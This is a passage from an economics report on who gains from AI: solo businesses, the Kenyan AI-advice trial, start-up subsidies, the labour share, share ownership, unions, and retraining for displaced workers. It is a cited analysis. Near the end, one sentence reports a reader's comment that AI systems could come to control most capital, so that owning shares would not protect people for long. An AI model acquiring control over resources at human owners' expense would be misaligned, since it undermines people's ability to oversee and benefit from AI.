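Other figures on hiring are more hopeful. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Bank of America analysts found a 15.1 percent rise in filings likely to lead to hiring in the year to January 2026, though filings with explicit plans to pay wages fell by 4.4 percent. The analysts looked at the whole economy and Palagashvili at four sectors, so both can be right. In January 2026 the Census Bureau also stopped counting filings linked to internet sales as likely employers, so figures from before and after the change may not be comparable.

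Some one-person businesses do grow. Davis, who has studied them, says a modest share of those that start with no plan to hire eventually do. In a 2025 survey, nearly a third of American firms without employees said they planned to add staff within a year, according to Fed Small Business' *2026 chartbook on nonemployer firms* (2026). But the Census Bureau's projections suggest that most such firms will stay small. The surge in business filings during the pandemic led to more business openings and jobs, according to earlier Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond research cited in O'Trakoun's *Application Accepted* (2026). But people who started businesses then did not have software that could replace a first employee. Gusto's *Leaner Startups, More Founders* describes slower staff growth at recent start-ups in the industries where AI is most useful.

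### New firms in China and new products online

Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, studied more than 12 million firms that registered in China between 2021 and 2024. They divided the country into 166,156 cells of about five square kilometres. They then compared cells where somebody had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019 with other cells in the same city, before and after the release of ChatGPT.

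Each marked cell gained about five more new firms per quarter than its unmarked neighbours. Nationwide, this adds up to about 51,000 firms a quarter, or 6 percent of all new registrations. The whole increase came from small firms, with registered capital below one million yuan (about $140,000), while fewer large firms registered. First-time founders became more common and founding teams got smaller.

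This is stronger evidence of cause than the American filings, because the researchers compare nearby places that share a city government and economy. Places with many patents for other technologies did not have a similar surge. The national total is less certain, since some founders may simply have registered in one district instead of the next, although Cai and colleagues tested for such shifts.

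The pattern gives limited hope to people leaving factories and building sites. Retail, business services and online platforms gained the most new firms, while construction and manufacturing had slightly fewer. The gains were also in neighbourhoods that already had people with AI skills, so the results may not apply in a town where a parcel depot has just closed.

Registers also don't show whether customers want what the new firms sell. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) examines this using 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new digital products and users vote for the best. Launches rose by 40 percent between 2022 and 2023, and by 2025 the number from solo founders had grown nearly 90 percent more than the number from teams. Many of the new solo founders released a product once and did not update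 it in the following year, while teams took a larger share of the top places than before.

Competition among similar products may be part of the problem. One of the 112 studies reviewed in *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (Lu, Zhao and Zheng, 2026) found that the share of distinctive launches on Product Hunt fell from 25 to 16 percent after ChatGPT's release. AI makes apps easier for everyone to build, and customers have limited attention. A local dog groomer faces less of this competition than someone selling an app because her rivals have to be nearby.

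### AI advice for shopkeepers in Kenya

A randomised trial gives firmer evidence of what AI does for a business. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 640 Kenyan owners of small businesses such as fast-food stands, poultry farms and car washes. Some were randomly assigned an assistant that answered questions over WhatsApp using GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The others received a written business guide, which only one person later mentioned when describing changes to their business.

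The researchers measured revenue and profit for two months. Access to the assistant had no detectable effect on the average owner, but the effect differed with how well owners had been doing before the trial. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the published version, reports that owners who had been below the median did nearly 10 percent worse with AI, while those above it may have gained over 15 percent. The 2024 draft put the loss at 8 percent, so these sizes are approximate.

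Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and received similar advice. The typical owner got nearly two dozen suggestions, but the two groups acted on different ones. Weaker owners tended to follow general tips to cut prices and advertise more, while stronger owners found suggestions that suited their own business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a detergent that car-wash customers wanted.

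Cutting prices can do a lot of damage to a small trader. Suppose she buys items for 80 cents each and sells 100 a week at $1, making a profit of $20. If she cuts the price to 90 cents, she has to sell 200 to make the same profit. If she also spends $5 on an advert, she has to sell 250.

In call centres, by contrast, the least skilled agents gained most, probably because their AI assistant dealt with only one specific problem at a time. A shopkeeper has to decide which problem to solve first and whether the advice suits her area. Lu and colleagues also report that AI can make founders both more confident and more overconfident, though much of the research they cover is on people who were not running a business.

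The trial ran from May to November 2023, according to *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). Today's models are far more capable, and a good one might ask about the shopkeeper's costs before suggesting a lower price. New trials should show whether that is enough. Bhattacharya, Roessler and Tibanywana (2026) have registered one in Tanzania, *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed*. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes another, which uses AI as a mentor for entrepreneurs in Kampala.

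The Kenyan owners were also a select group. The median participant was 26, had a college degree and had already run the business for a year. The trial therefore doesn't show what would happen to a 50-year-old who has never run a business and has just lost a shop job.

### Paying unemployed people to start a business

Germany has tried to help unemployed people start businesses on a large scale. In the early 2000s it offered two kinds of payment. One continued a person's unemployment benefit for six months, with an extra sum for social insurance. The other paid €600 a month in the first year, €360 in the second and €240 in the third.

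Caliendo and Künn (2011), in *Start-up Subsidies for the Unemployed*, followed people who took either payment. Five years later, more than 80 percent were working, either in their own business or for an employer. They were more likely to have work, and had higher incomes, than similar unemployed people who had taken neither. The benefits tended to be largest for people with poor job prospects.

Comparing subsidised founders with other unemployed people would exaggerate the effect of start-up payments, because people who apply for them are more likely to have savings, a trade they can sell or a first customer. Suppose 80 of 100 subsidised founders have work after five years, against 55 of 100 other unemployed people. If 70 of the founders would have had work without the payment, it helped 10 people, not the 25 that the simple comparison suggests.

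Caliendo and Künn dealt with this by matching. They compared each founder with unemployed people of similar age, schooling, work history and region who had not taken a payment. Matching can only use characteristics that researchers can observe, so if the founders were also more determined, or already had a customer waiting, the estimate is still too high. The comparison also doesn't show how many founders would have started the same business without the money.

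A randomised trial in the United States had weaker results. *Behind the GATE Experiment* (Fairlie, Karlan and Zinman, 2015) studied free business training and advice, offered by lottery among more than 4,000 applicants. Among people who were unemployed when the trial began, the offer increased business ownership at first, but the difference faded. The training had no effect on sales, earnings or the number of employees. The two results don't contradict each other, because the German payments lasted long enough to replace some lost income, while the US trial offered training and advice rather than money. Cash grants without conditions can also lead people to start businesses, particularly in poor countries.

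The German businesses were usually small. *Subsidized Start-Ups out of Unemployment* (Caliendo and other colleagues, 2015) later compared subsidised businesses with those of founders who had not been unemployed. More of the subsidised businesses had survived after 19 months, but they earned less, grew less and introduced fewer new products. The subsidised founders also had less experience in their industry and less money to invest. Germany's payments look like a reasonable way to help some unemployed people earn a living, but they do not seem to work well for creating jobs for others.

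### What founders earn and how long they last

About a fifth of new American workplaces with staff close within a year and about half within five years, according to long-running figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Some close because the owner retires or takes a better job. One-person businesses open and close more easily. People in jobs exposed to AI are more likely to enter solo self-employment and also more likely to return to a job, according to research summarised by eTrade for all.

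Founders who stay in business also typically earn less than they might expect. *Does Entrepreneurship Pay?* (Hamilton, 2000) compared self-employed American men in the 1980s with similar men who had jobs. After ten years in business, the median founder earned 35 percent less than he would have earned as an employee. Average earnings hide this gap because a few very successful owners pull them up.

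Self-employed people tend to understate their income in surveys, by about 25 percent according to *Are Household Surveys Like Tax Forms?* (Hurst, Li and Pugsley, 2014). If Hamilton's founders reported $65 for every $100 an employee earned, they may have earned about $87, which would cut the gap from 35 to 13 percent. But Hamilton also left out benefits such as employer health insurance, which would widen the gap. He concluded that many people accept lower pay because they like being their own boss. That independence is worth less to a displaced worker who only wants her old income back than to someone who left a job to be independent.

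The people who most need another source of income are often the least able to survive a bad first year in business. In the Federal Reserve survey, 64 percent of firms without employees used the owner's personal funds when they had money problems, compared with 54 percent of firms with staff. Many of the 6.1 million American workers in occupations with high exposure to AI and low capacity to adapt have little savings to fall back on.

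### Leaving the payroll

Self-employed Americans normally go without the minimum wage, overtime pay and unemployment insurance that the law gives most employees, and they have no employer who might cover part of their health insurance. They also pay both halves of the payroll tax that funds pensions and health care for older people. Their rate is 15.3 percent instead of 7.65, which adds about $2,600 a year on a profit of $40,000. The loss is smaller in a country such as the United Kingdom, where everyone can use a tax-funded health service, although self-employed people there still get no sick pay from an employer.

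Portable benefits schemes instead give each worker an account that she owns and keeps when she changes jobs or works for herself. She, her clients and her employers can all pay into it. By July 2026, ten American states had passed laws for voluntary schemes, according to Palagashvili, who wants Congress to pass a national law. The state laws share the principle that paying into a worker's account should not by itself decide whether she is an employee. Without that protection, a company that contributes to a contractor's health insurance risks a court classifying her as an employee.

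The value of voluntary accounts depends on how much is paid into them. If clients add 5 percent to a contractor's $40,000 in fees, the account receives $2,000 a year, a third of the cost of a $6,000 health plan. Making it safer to give contractors a few benefits may also encourage companies to replace employees with contractors, who cost less. This risk is greatest for cleaners, drivers and call-centre agents, because companies could easily contract out their work and they have little power to bargain over fees. Consultants who set their own prices can raise them to cover insurance.

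### A lower-paid job or a start-up

Suppose a displaced office clerk can either take a receptionist's job that pays $36,000 a year plus health insurance worth $6,000, or spend $5,000 of her savings to open a dog-grooming business. If the business survives, she earns $20,000 in the first year, $45,000 in the second and $55,000 a year from the third. If it fails, she earns $15,000 in the first year, closes it, looks for work for three months and then takes the receptionist's job. These amounts are invented and leave out taxes.

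| | Takes the job | Business survives | Business fails after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $42,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| Year 2 | $42,000 | $45,000 | $31,500 |
| Year 3 | $42,000 | $55,000 | $42,000 |
| Three-year total | $126,000 | $115,000 | $83,500 |

With an even chance of survival, starting the business brings in $99,250 on average over three years, $26,750 less than the job. After that, a surviving business earns $13,000 a year more than the job, but half of such businesses have closed, so the average gain is $6,500 a year. At that rate, she would catch up just over seven years after starting. A later failure would usually cost her more, because she would spend longer on a low income.

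Suppose AI saves her $2,000 on setting up and $3,000 a year on advertising and bookings. If the business survives, she now does as well as in the job after three years. Allowing for the risk of failure, she catches up after a little over five years instead of seven. However, AI does not bring her more customers in the first year, and she may lose some of the saving if other groomers use the same tools and cut their prices. Wage insurance, which temporarily tops up the pay of displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs, would make the receptionist's job even more attractive.

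The comparison changes if she would need a year to find the receptionist's job, whether she looks now or after the business fails. Waiting for the job would then bring in $84,000 over three years, and the business $83,500 on average. Any unemployment benefit would put waiting ahead, while a German-style payment would put the business ahead. In a town where no employer is hiring, starting a business may well be her best choice, but her neighbours may also have lost their jobs and might spend less on dog grooming.

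## Who receives the gains: wages, prices and ownership

Most people who lose a job look for another one instead of opening a business. Apart from any public help, their gains from AI depend on what employers pay, what shops and landlords charge, and what savings they have.

### Workers' part of national income

US statistics include two measures of the labour share. The wider one divides the pay and benefits of all employees by gross domestic income, the economy's total wages, profits, rents and other earnings. This share was 49.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Employees are on course to receive less than half of the year's income for the first time since records began in 1929. The narrower measure covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate of what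 self-employed people earn from their own labour. That share was 52.7 percent in the same quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

As in the task model, if output rises faster than pay, pay can rise while workers' share of income falls. That happened in the United States in the year to the third quarter of 2026, when output per hour rose by 2.4 percent and hourly pay, after inflation, by 0.7 percent. Each percentage point of national income that shifts away from workers is about $330 billion a year, or $2,100 for every wage and salary job.

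The labour share also counts a software engineer's bonus the same way as a cleaner's wage. As econjared points out in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, it could rise because the best-paid did well while low earners fell behind.

Most of the American decline came before generative AI. The narrower share averaged 62.4 percent in the 1980s, 61.7 percent in the 1990s and 55.5 percent since the start of 2020, according to S&P Global (2026). A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that it has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. So workers had already lost about 6 of the 9 points lost since the 1990s before ChatGPT existed.

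Economists disagree about how much each older cause contributed. In Roytburg (2026), *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, credits the productivity gains behind the latest fall in labor's share of income to a decade of ordinary automation, tighter cost control and investment. In Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity*, the historian Joseph McCartin names the weakening of unions as one cause. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share*, by Audoly, Guerin and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compares the fall since the pandemic with earlier ones. It finds that the share moved with the business cycle much as before, and that shifts of activity between industries contributed about as much as before. This is evidence against a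 new cause having taken over, though it doesn't rule out a small one.

A rough calculation suggests that AI's direct effect on the labour share is small. Workers say generative AI saves them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. If employers had turned all of that time into extra output without raising pay, the labour share would now be about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points lower than without AI. The true effect is probably smaller, since workers may keep some of the time for themselves.

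AI can also lower labour's share of income through investment. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that data centres are drawing investment away from houses and factories. A data centre employs very few people for its cost, so demand for labour falls even if AI replaces no workers. Krugman expects this to slow wage growth, not cause mass unemployment.

The global decline is smaller. In a September 2024 update to its *World Employment and Social Outlook*, the ILO estimated that the global labour share had fallen by 1.6 percentage points since 2004, and that nearly 40 percent of the fall came in the pandemic years of 2020 to 2022.

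In the 1990s, a few technology firms received the first gains from computers. Wages rose later, as cheap software spread to other businesses. Daco sees no guarantee that AI will follow the same timetable.

### Who owns the shares

When profits grow faster than pay, people who own companies gain. In the speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) cites the Federal Reserve's distributional accounts, in which the poorer half of American households hold less than 3 percent of household wealth and the richest 0.1 percent hold 15 percent.

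Share ownership is even more concentrated. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), an essay on AI and inequality by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives the split for 2023. The table applies that split to a hypothetical $10 trillion rise in the value of American households' shares, assuming 132 million households and the same percentage gain for every owner.

| US households by wealth | Part of all shares | Average gain per household |
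|---|---|---|
| Richest 1 percent | 54% | $4.1 million |
| Next 9 percent | 39% | $328,000 |
| Next 40 percent | 6% | $11,400 |
| Poorer half | 1% | $1,500 |

Even $1,500 is too high a figure for the typical household in the poorer half, because 42 percent of Americans owned no shares in 2022. About half of these poorer households' wealth is in housing. Trammell and Patel expect an ordinary house to gain little from automation, since it isn't used to produce chips, robots or energy.

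Workplace pensions are the usual way for a cleaner or cashier to own shares. In recent surveys by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, about half of private-sector employees in the lowest-paid quarter of jobs could join a retirement plan at work, and only about a quarter did. A worker who needs her whole wage for rent can't easily save part of it, even if her employer would add to it.

Since July 2025, the law in Australia has required employers to pay 12 percent of an employee's ordinary earnings, on top of wages, into a retirement fund. The fund usually invests much of the money in shares. For a cleaner earning A$55,000, the contribution is A$6,600 a year. She normally can't withdraw it until about 60, so it won't cover her bills if a machine takes her job at 45. Employers may also have given smaller pay rises to afford the contributions.

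Pension funds mostly hold companies that trade on a stock exchange. The newest AI firms often stay private for years, and US rules largely reserve direct investment in private companies for people with an income above $200,000 or a net worth above $1 million, not counting their home. Trammell and Patel report that private firms hold 19 percent of American corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000. One reason they offer is that small investors can't check the value of secret technology, so they pay less for it than a large fund with its own experts would.

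Ordinary savers have some exposure to private AI companies such as OpenAI, because listed companies such as Microsoft own parts of them. In August 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to make it easier for workplace retirement plans to hold private assets. That could help a nurse with a pension account, but not a kitchen porter without one. Private assets also have higher fees and are harder to sell.

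### Which prices fall

Lower prices benefit even people who own nothing. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus (2004) estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers.

The table shows how much a low-wage household that spends $35,000 a year would save if AI lowered prices. The share of spending that goes to each category roughly follows the Bureau of Labor Statistics' spending surveys for the poorest fifth of Americans. The price cuts are invented, and each is measured against what the item would cost without AI.

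| Item | Yearly spending | Assumed price cut | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing and utilities | $14,000 | 0% | $0 |
| Food | $5,600 | 2% | $112 |
| Transport | $5,250 | 3% | $158 |
| Health care | $3,500 | 3% | $105 |
| Everything else | $6,650 | 5% | $332 |
| Total | $35,000 | 2% | $707 |

Households spend the most on things that AI does the least to make cheaper. Rent depends on land and the number of homes in a city. Software can cut a supermarket's office costs, but shoppers still pay for ingredients, transport and the building. Prices are likely to fall most for insurance, phone contracts, entertainment and other services that companies deliver through paperwork or screens, and richer households buy more of these services.

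Housing could even become more expensive. Krugman lists house building among the investments that AI spending is crowding out, and fewer new homes would raise rents. A 5 percent rise in this household's housing costs would add $700, cancelling everything it saved from cheaper goods.

Whether a company passes a saving on to its customers depends on competition. If three delivery firms all cut their costs by 10 percent, one of them can win customers by charging less, and the others have to follow. A firm with no rivals can hold its price and keep the saving as profit. Barr thinks the number of competing AI developers matters for the same reason, because a few dominant suppliers could charge the delivery firms more for the software.

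### Bargaining for part of the saving

Employees who don't own shares can still get part of the savings from a machine through their pay. Barr said at Yale in November 2026 that workers' bargaining power will help determine who benefits from AI, according to IANS's *US* (2026).

Workers' bargaining power comes from what their employer would lose if they stopped working. A warehouse picker who asks on her own for a raise out of the savings from new robots has little bargaining power, because the company can replace her within days. If all 300 pickers at the warehouse stop work together in the week before Christmas, the company could lose more than the raises would cost.

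Dockworkers have unusual power of this kind, since a port strike holds up thousands of other businesses. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents workers at ports on the US East and Gulf coasts, struck for three days in October 2024. In February 2025 its members ratified a six-year contract that lifts the basic hourly wage from $39 to $63. The contract bans equipment that works without any human involvement. Ports may still install semi-automated cranes, but they have to add a worker for each additional crane.

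That contract protects jobs by limiting how much labour the machines can save, so shippers and eventually shoppers pay more than they otherwise might. In 1960 the American West Coast dockworkers' union instead let employers mechanise freely, in return for about $29 million over five and a half years towards guaranteed earnings and early retirement. Ports kept the full saving in labour, and the dockworkers received a share of the money. The deal hurt people who would have become dockworkers later, who had no vote on it.

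Under the Culinary Workers Union's 2023 contracts with the large Las Vegas casino companies, a hotel worker who loses her job to technology, including AI, can receive $2,000 for each year of service. A housekeeper with ten years of service would get $20,000, a little over half a year's pay at the national average for her occupation. The cost also gives the hotel a reason to move her to another job instead.

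Few American service workers can negotiate anything like this. Farber, Herbst, Kuziemko and Naidu (2021) found in *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* that union members have earned roughly 10 to 20 percent more than similar non-members since the 1930s. But only 5.9 percent of private-sector employees belonged to a union in 2024, and a vote to unionize doesn't guarantee a contract. Workers at an Amazon warehouse in New York chose a union in April 2022 and had no contract three years later.

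German works councils let employees influence decisions without striking, and they may help explain why German factories kept their existing workers when they introduced robots. They have a weaker record of raising pay. In *What Does Codetermination Do?*, Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2022) reviewed research on works councils and on employees' seats on company boards, in Germany and elsewhere, and found zero or small positive effects on wages and job stability. One of their explanations is that the laws give workers little real authority. A council that can delay a new system until the employer offers retraining helps clerks, but it can't make the company share its profit.

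### The case for pro-worker AI

In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson argue that AI can either replace people or give them new abilities, and that incentives determine which kind companies build. They want to steer companies towards the second kind. For example, a tool that guides a care assistant through checks that only a nurse could do before would let her take on more valuable work. A system that schedules and times her visits might save her employer money without making her more skilled.

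They think American companies lean too far towards replacing workers, partly because the tax system favours this. A firm pays payroll tax on a worker's wages but can deduct the cost of a machine. They propose taxing labour and equipment more evenly, limiting surveillance at work, funding research on tools that complement people, and giving the government its own AI experts, who could also judge which tools schools and hospitals should buy.

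In an experiment Barr describes, college-educated professionals wrote short reports and analyses 40 percent faster with AI, and their work was 18 percent better. Those who had done worst without AI improved most. But non-technical workers may be slower to benefit. In a Federal Reserve survey that Barr cites, 43 percent of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10 percent of those with a high school education or less.

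A tool that helps each worker can still reduce the number of workers an employer needs and lower other people's pay. If care assistants learn to do nurses' checks, assistants may earn more and nurses less. Officials deciding which research to fund would have to predict such effects before a product exists, even though the same model can first draft replies for a customer service agent and later send them without her.

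Trammell and Patel have a more basic objection. They accept that policy can steer technology for a while, but they argue that if wages keep rising, a machine that replaces people entirely becomes more profitable every year, so somebody will eventually build it. On that view, pro-worker AI only delays full replacement. Even so, 20 more years of rising wages would last the rest of a 45-year-old cleaner's career.

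### If machines could do all the work

Trammell and Patel's own argument is about that later stage. It revises economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 thesis that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated unless wars or taxes interrupt the process.

People own capital much more unequally than they earn income. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Before redistribution it is 0.42 for American incomes, 0.75 for wealth and, by one estimate, above 0.9 for shares.

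They add that large fortunes tend to grow faster than small savings. Rich people save a larger share of their income, can pay for better advice and can buy into private firms. This alone would steadily widen the wealth gap.

A third limit on inequality so far, according to Trammell and Patel, has been that capital needs workers. A builder with two hammers gains little from a third, so each extra hammer earns less, while the builder who can use it becomes more valuable. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has been a poor substitute for labour in the United States.

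The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. In the standard model, when capital per worker grows by some factor, the ratio of capital's income to labour's income changes like this:

new ratio = old ratio × (growth factor)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)

Start with workers receiving 60 percent of income, and hold technology fixed:

| Capital per worker | Labour share if σ = 0.5 | Labour share if σ = 2 |
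|---|---|---|
| Today | 60% | 60% |
| Twice as much | 75% | 51% |
| Ten times as much | 94% | 32% |

Accumulating capital raises workers' share of income if σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, is below 1, and raises owners' share if σ is above 1. Wages can still grow when owners' share rises. For example, if σ is 2 and capital increases tenfold, the wage rises by 87 percent, while capital income per worker becomes almost six times as large.

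The argument depends on the premise that AI and robots will push σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, above 1, because a robot can be useful without a person to operate it. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes the extreme case with the equation Y = A F(K, L + M), where output Y depends on technology A, ordinary capital K, and the sum of human labour L and machine labour M. Because the two kinds of labour are interchangeable, an employer will pay a person no more than a machine would cost for the same work. If a robot could do everything a picker does for $20,000 a year, her pay could not stay above about $20,000, and it would fall further as robots became cheaper.

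Nearly all income would then go to people who own capital, and those with the most would pull further ahead. Trammell and Patel calculate that even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income could settle at around 0.95. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Poor countries could no longer catch up in the usual way, by combining imported machines with plentiful labour. Trammell and Patel recommend a steep tax on capital, coordinated between countries.

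The conclusion follows from the premises, so critics have to reject one of them. One reply is that people will still want other people to care for them, teach their children and serve their dinner. As machine-made goods became cheap, households could spend more of their income on such services, and the labour share would hold up. Trammell and Patel answer that a machine only has to come close enough to a person in each job that customers don't shift their spending towards the human version as machine output grows.

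Nobody has good evidence on how people would choose, because no machine yet offers care or company that most people would accept as a close substitute for a person's. Klarna's customers mostly make do with a chatbot for simple questions, which favours Trammell and Patel's view, but answering a question about a payment is very different from helping someone bathe. Even if people keep preferring human service, workers' income from it would depend on how much the owners of machines want to spend on being looked after.

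Another reply is that the argument describes a possible long-run outcome better than it describes the next ten years. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that the essay cites, the combined forecasts gave a 25 percent chance that machines will be able to do all human work by 2058, and a 50 percent chance by just after 2100. Since the survey, AI has mostly advanced faster than forecasters expected, so those dates may be too late. But the American labour share is still about half, and robots still struggle to pick strawberries and clean hotel rooms.

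Some readers thought the essay was too optimistic about people's prospects. One comment under it argues that AI systems could end up controlling most capital because they would know more about new investments than human owners. In that case, owning a lot of shares would not protect anyone for long.

### One warehouse worker's tally

The amounts in this example are invented. An American warehouse worker earns $20 an hour, or $41,600 a year, rents her home, spends $35,000 a year and has $8,000 in a retirement account. Her employer brings in robots. The table covers three cases: a union wins her a 5 percent raise, she gets a 1 percent raise without a union, or she loses her job, spends three months out of work and then takes another job at 15 percent less pay. AI raises the value of her shares by 10 percent and lowers her cost of living as in the household budget above.

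| Way of gaining, first year | Keeps job, with union | Keeps job, no union | Loses job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | +$2,080 | +$416 | −$15,080 |
| Lower prices | +$700 | +$700 | +$700 |
| Own business | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Ownership of capital | +$800 | +$800 | +$800 |
| Public payments or services | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | +$3,580 | +$1,916 | −$13,580 |

The business row is zero because the worker doesn't start a business. The last row leaves out unemployment benefit and assumes that the government pays out none of AI's profits. The $800 is a one-off rise in savings that she can't easily spend before retirement, whereas a raise adds to her pay every year. Without the $800, a worker who keeps her job but has no union gains about $21 a week.

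If she loses the job, she would need about $144,000 in shares, 18 times what she has, to break even in the first year from a 10 percent gain. With her actual savings, the prices she pays would have to fall by 41 percent for her to break even.

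## Support for people between jobs

The warehouse worker who loses her job to robots is $13,580 worse off in the first year. Even after finding new work, people who lose a steady job often earn less for a decade or longer, which economists call an earnings scar. Unemployment benefits cover the first months, and retraining and wage insurance are meant to reduce the loss that follows. Most of the evidence on all three comes from people who lost jobs to imports or recessions, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

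### How long the loss lasts

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) used Pennsylvania's pay records for 1974 to 1986 to follow people who had spent at least six years with one employer. Five years after leaving, those who left firms that were shrinking fast earned about 25 percent less than similar workers. For an office clerk on $46,000, that would be $11,500 a year. The losses were large even for people who found work at similar firms.

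Layoffs lead to larger earnings losses when unemployment is high. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) found that, over the 20 years after a mass layoff, American men lost a total of 1.4 years of their old pay if national unemployment was below 6 percent when they lost the job, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent.

Long-serving workers who lose their jobs earn less afterward partly because they fit their old jobs unusually well. They knew the firm's customers and systems, and their managers knew what they could do. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2020) examines people in Washington State who lost jobs in the recession of 2007 to 2009. It attributes more than half of the fall in their hourly pay to the loss of a good match between worker and employer, and only 17 percent to moving to employers that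 generally pay less. A training course can't restore a good match, though it may help someone find the next one sooner.

Economists at Goldman Sachs followed more than 20,000 Americans in two long-running government surveys and picked out those who had lost jobs in the occupations that technology was shrinking fastest. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects*, these workers' earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less over the next ten years than those of people who never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. They took about a month longer to find work, and many moved down into more routine jobs. If the office clerk's colleagues' pay rose 20 percent over the decade, to $55,200, hers would rise 10 percent, to $50,600. That gap is much smaller than the one in Pennsylvania, partly because the Pennsylvanians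 had been in their jobs for a long time and so had more to lose.

In the Goldman study, losses were about half as large for younger, urban and college-educated workers, who changed occupation more readily. People under 26 suffer most in the payroll records because those records show young people failing to get hired, while the Goldman study follows people who already had jobs.

Goldman's October 2026 analysis suggests that AI layoffs are following the older pattern. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that finding a job now takes about five weeks longer and that workers aged 35 and over are affected most. The claim that the harm is long-lasting is still partly a forecast, because ChatGPT is only four years old and nobody has ten years of earnings data on people who lost work to it.

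### Why studies of trade retraining disagree

The United States has already tried to compensate workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a group of workers, their union or their employer could petition the Labor Department, and an investigator decided whether imports or the transfer of work abroad had cost the workers their jobs. Approved workers could get up to about two years of training, with income support while they studied. The programme has accepted no new groups since July 2022, when Congress let its authority lapse.

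In the official evaluation, Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012) compared people in the programme with unemployed people of similar age, schooling and past earnings who had not taken part. The participants earned about $3,300 less in the fourth year after losing their jobs.

Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, reached the opposite conclusion. Some investigators approved more petitions than others, and groups of workers were assigned to them almost at random. Hyman could therefore use earnings records for about 300,000 displaced workers to compare groups with lenient and strict investigators. Workers whose petitions succeeded gave up about $10,000 in income while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers whose petitions failed.

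One reason for the conflict is that workers choose whether to train. Suppose a factory closes and half its workers skip a training course because they have another job lined up. The other half have no offers and enrol. Even if the course adds $2,000 a year to their pay, they may still earn less than the first half, which would make the course seem to have lowered their pay. Comparing workers of the same age and schooling doesn't solve this, because administrative records don't show who had an offer.

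*What Works for the Unemployed?* (Humlum, Munch and Rasmussen, 2023) found that classroom training in Denmark raised employment by 25 percent two years after job loss. An ordinary comparison of the same people was biased and made the training look much worse. The study relied on Danish job centres assigning people to caseworkers more or less at random, and on some caseworkers favouring courses. The gains were larger for people in work that firms were moving abroad.

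The two American studies also cover different lengths of time. Someone who trains for two years has had only two years to benefit by the fourth year. Hyman's design gives better evidence of cause and effect, but it doesn't show that retraining undoes the lasting loss of earnings, since the yearly gain had disappeared by the tenth year.

The average also hides the many trainees who did not find work in the occupation they had trained for. *Adjusting to Automation*, a critique of American policy, reports that only 37 percent of those who trained under the programme did so. A large national trial at ordinary government job centres randomly assigned jobseekers to basic services, one-to-one help from staff, or that help plus money for training. Staff help raised earnings, but adding the training money brought no measurable further gain in the first 30 months.

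### Training designed with employers

Sectoral training prepares people for specific jobs in one industry, and employers help to design it. It has the best trial results of any American training. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth, Hendra and Schaberg, 2022) reviews randomised trials of several programmes for low-wage workers. Earnings after training rose by between just over 10 percent and more than 30 percent, depending on the programme.

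Most of the gain came from participants getting jobs in higher-paying industries and occupations, rather than from more of them being employed. The courses taught skills that many employers recognise and ended in a certificate. A single firm has little reason to pay for this training, because workers can take the skills to a rival. The programmes also helped with childcare, transport and interview practice, and their staff knew local employers well enough to get graduates interviews.

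The programmes also screened applicants for basic reading and arithmetic and for motivation. In WorkAdvance, a trial of four programmes with 2,564 people, roughly one applicant in five passed. Screening did not bias the results, since the lottery took place among people who had already passed, but it means the results describe only those people. Employers may trust a programme because it turns people away, and might stop recruiting from it if a government opened the same course to everyone.

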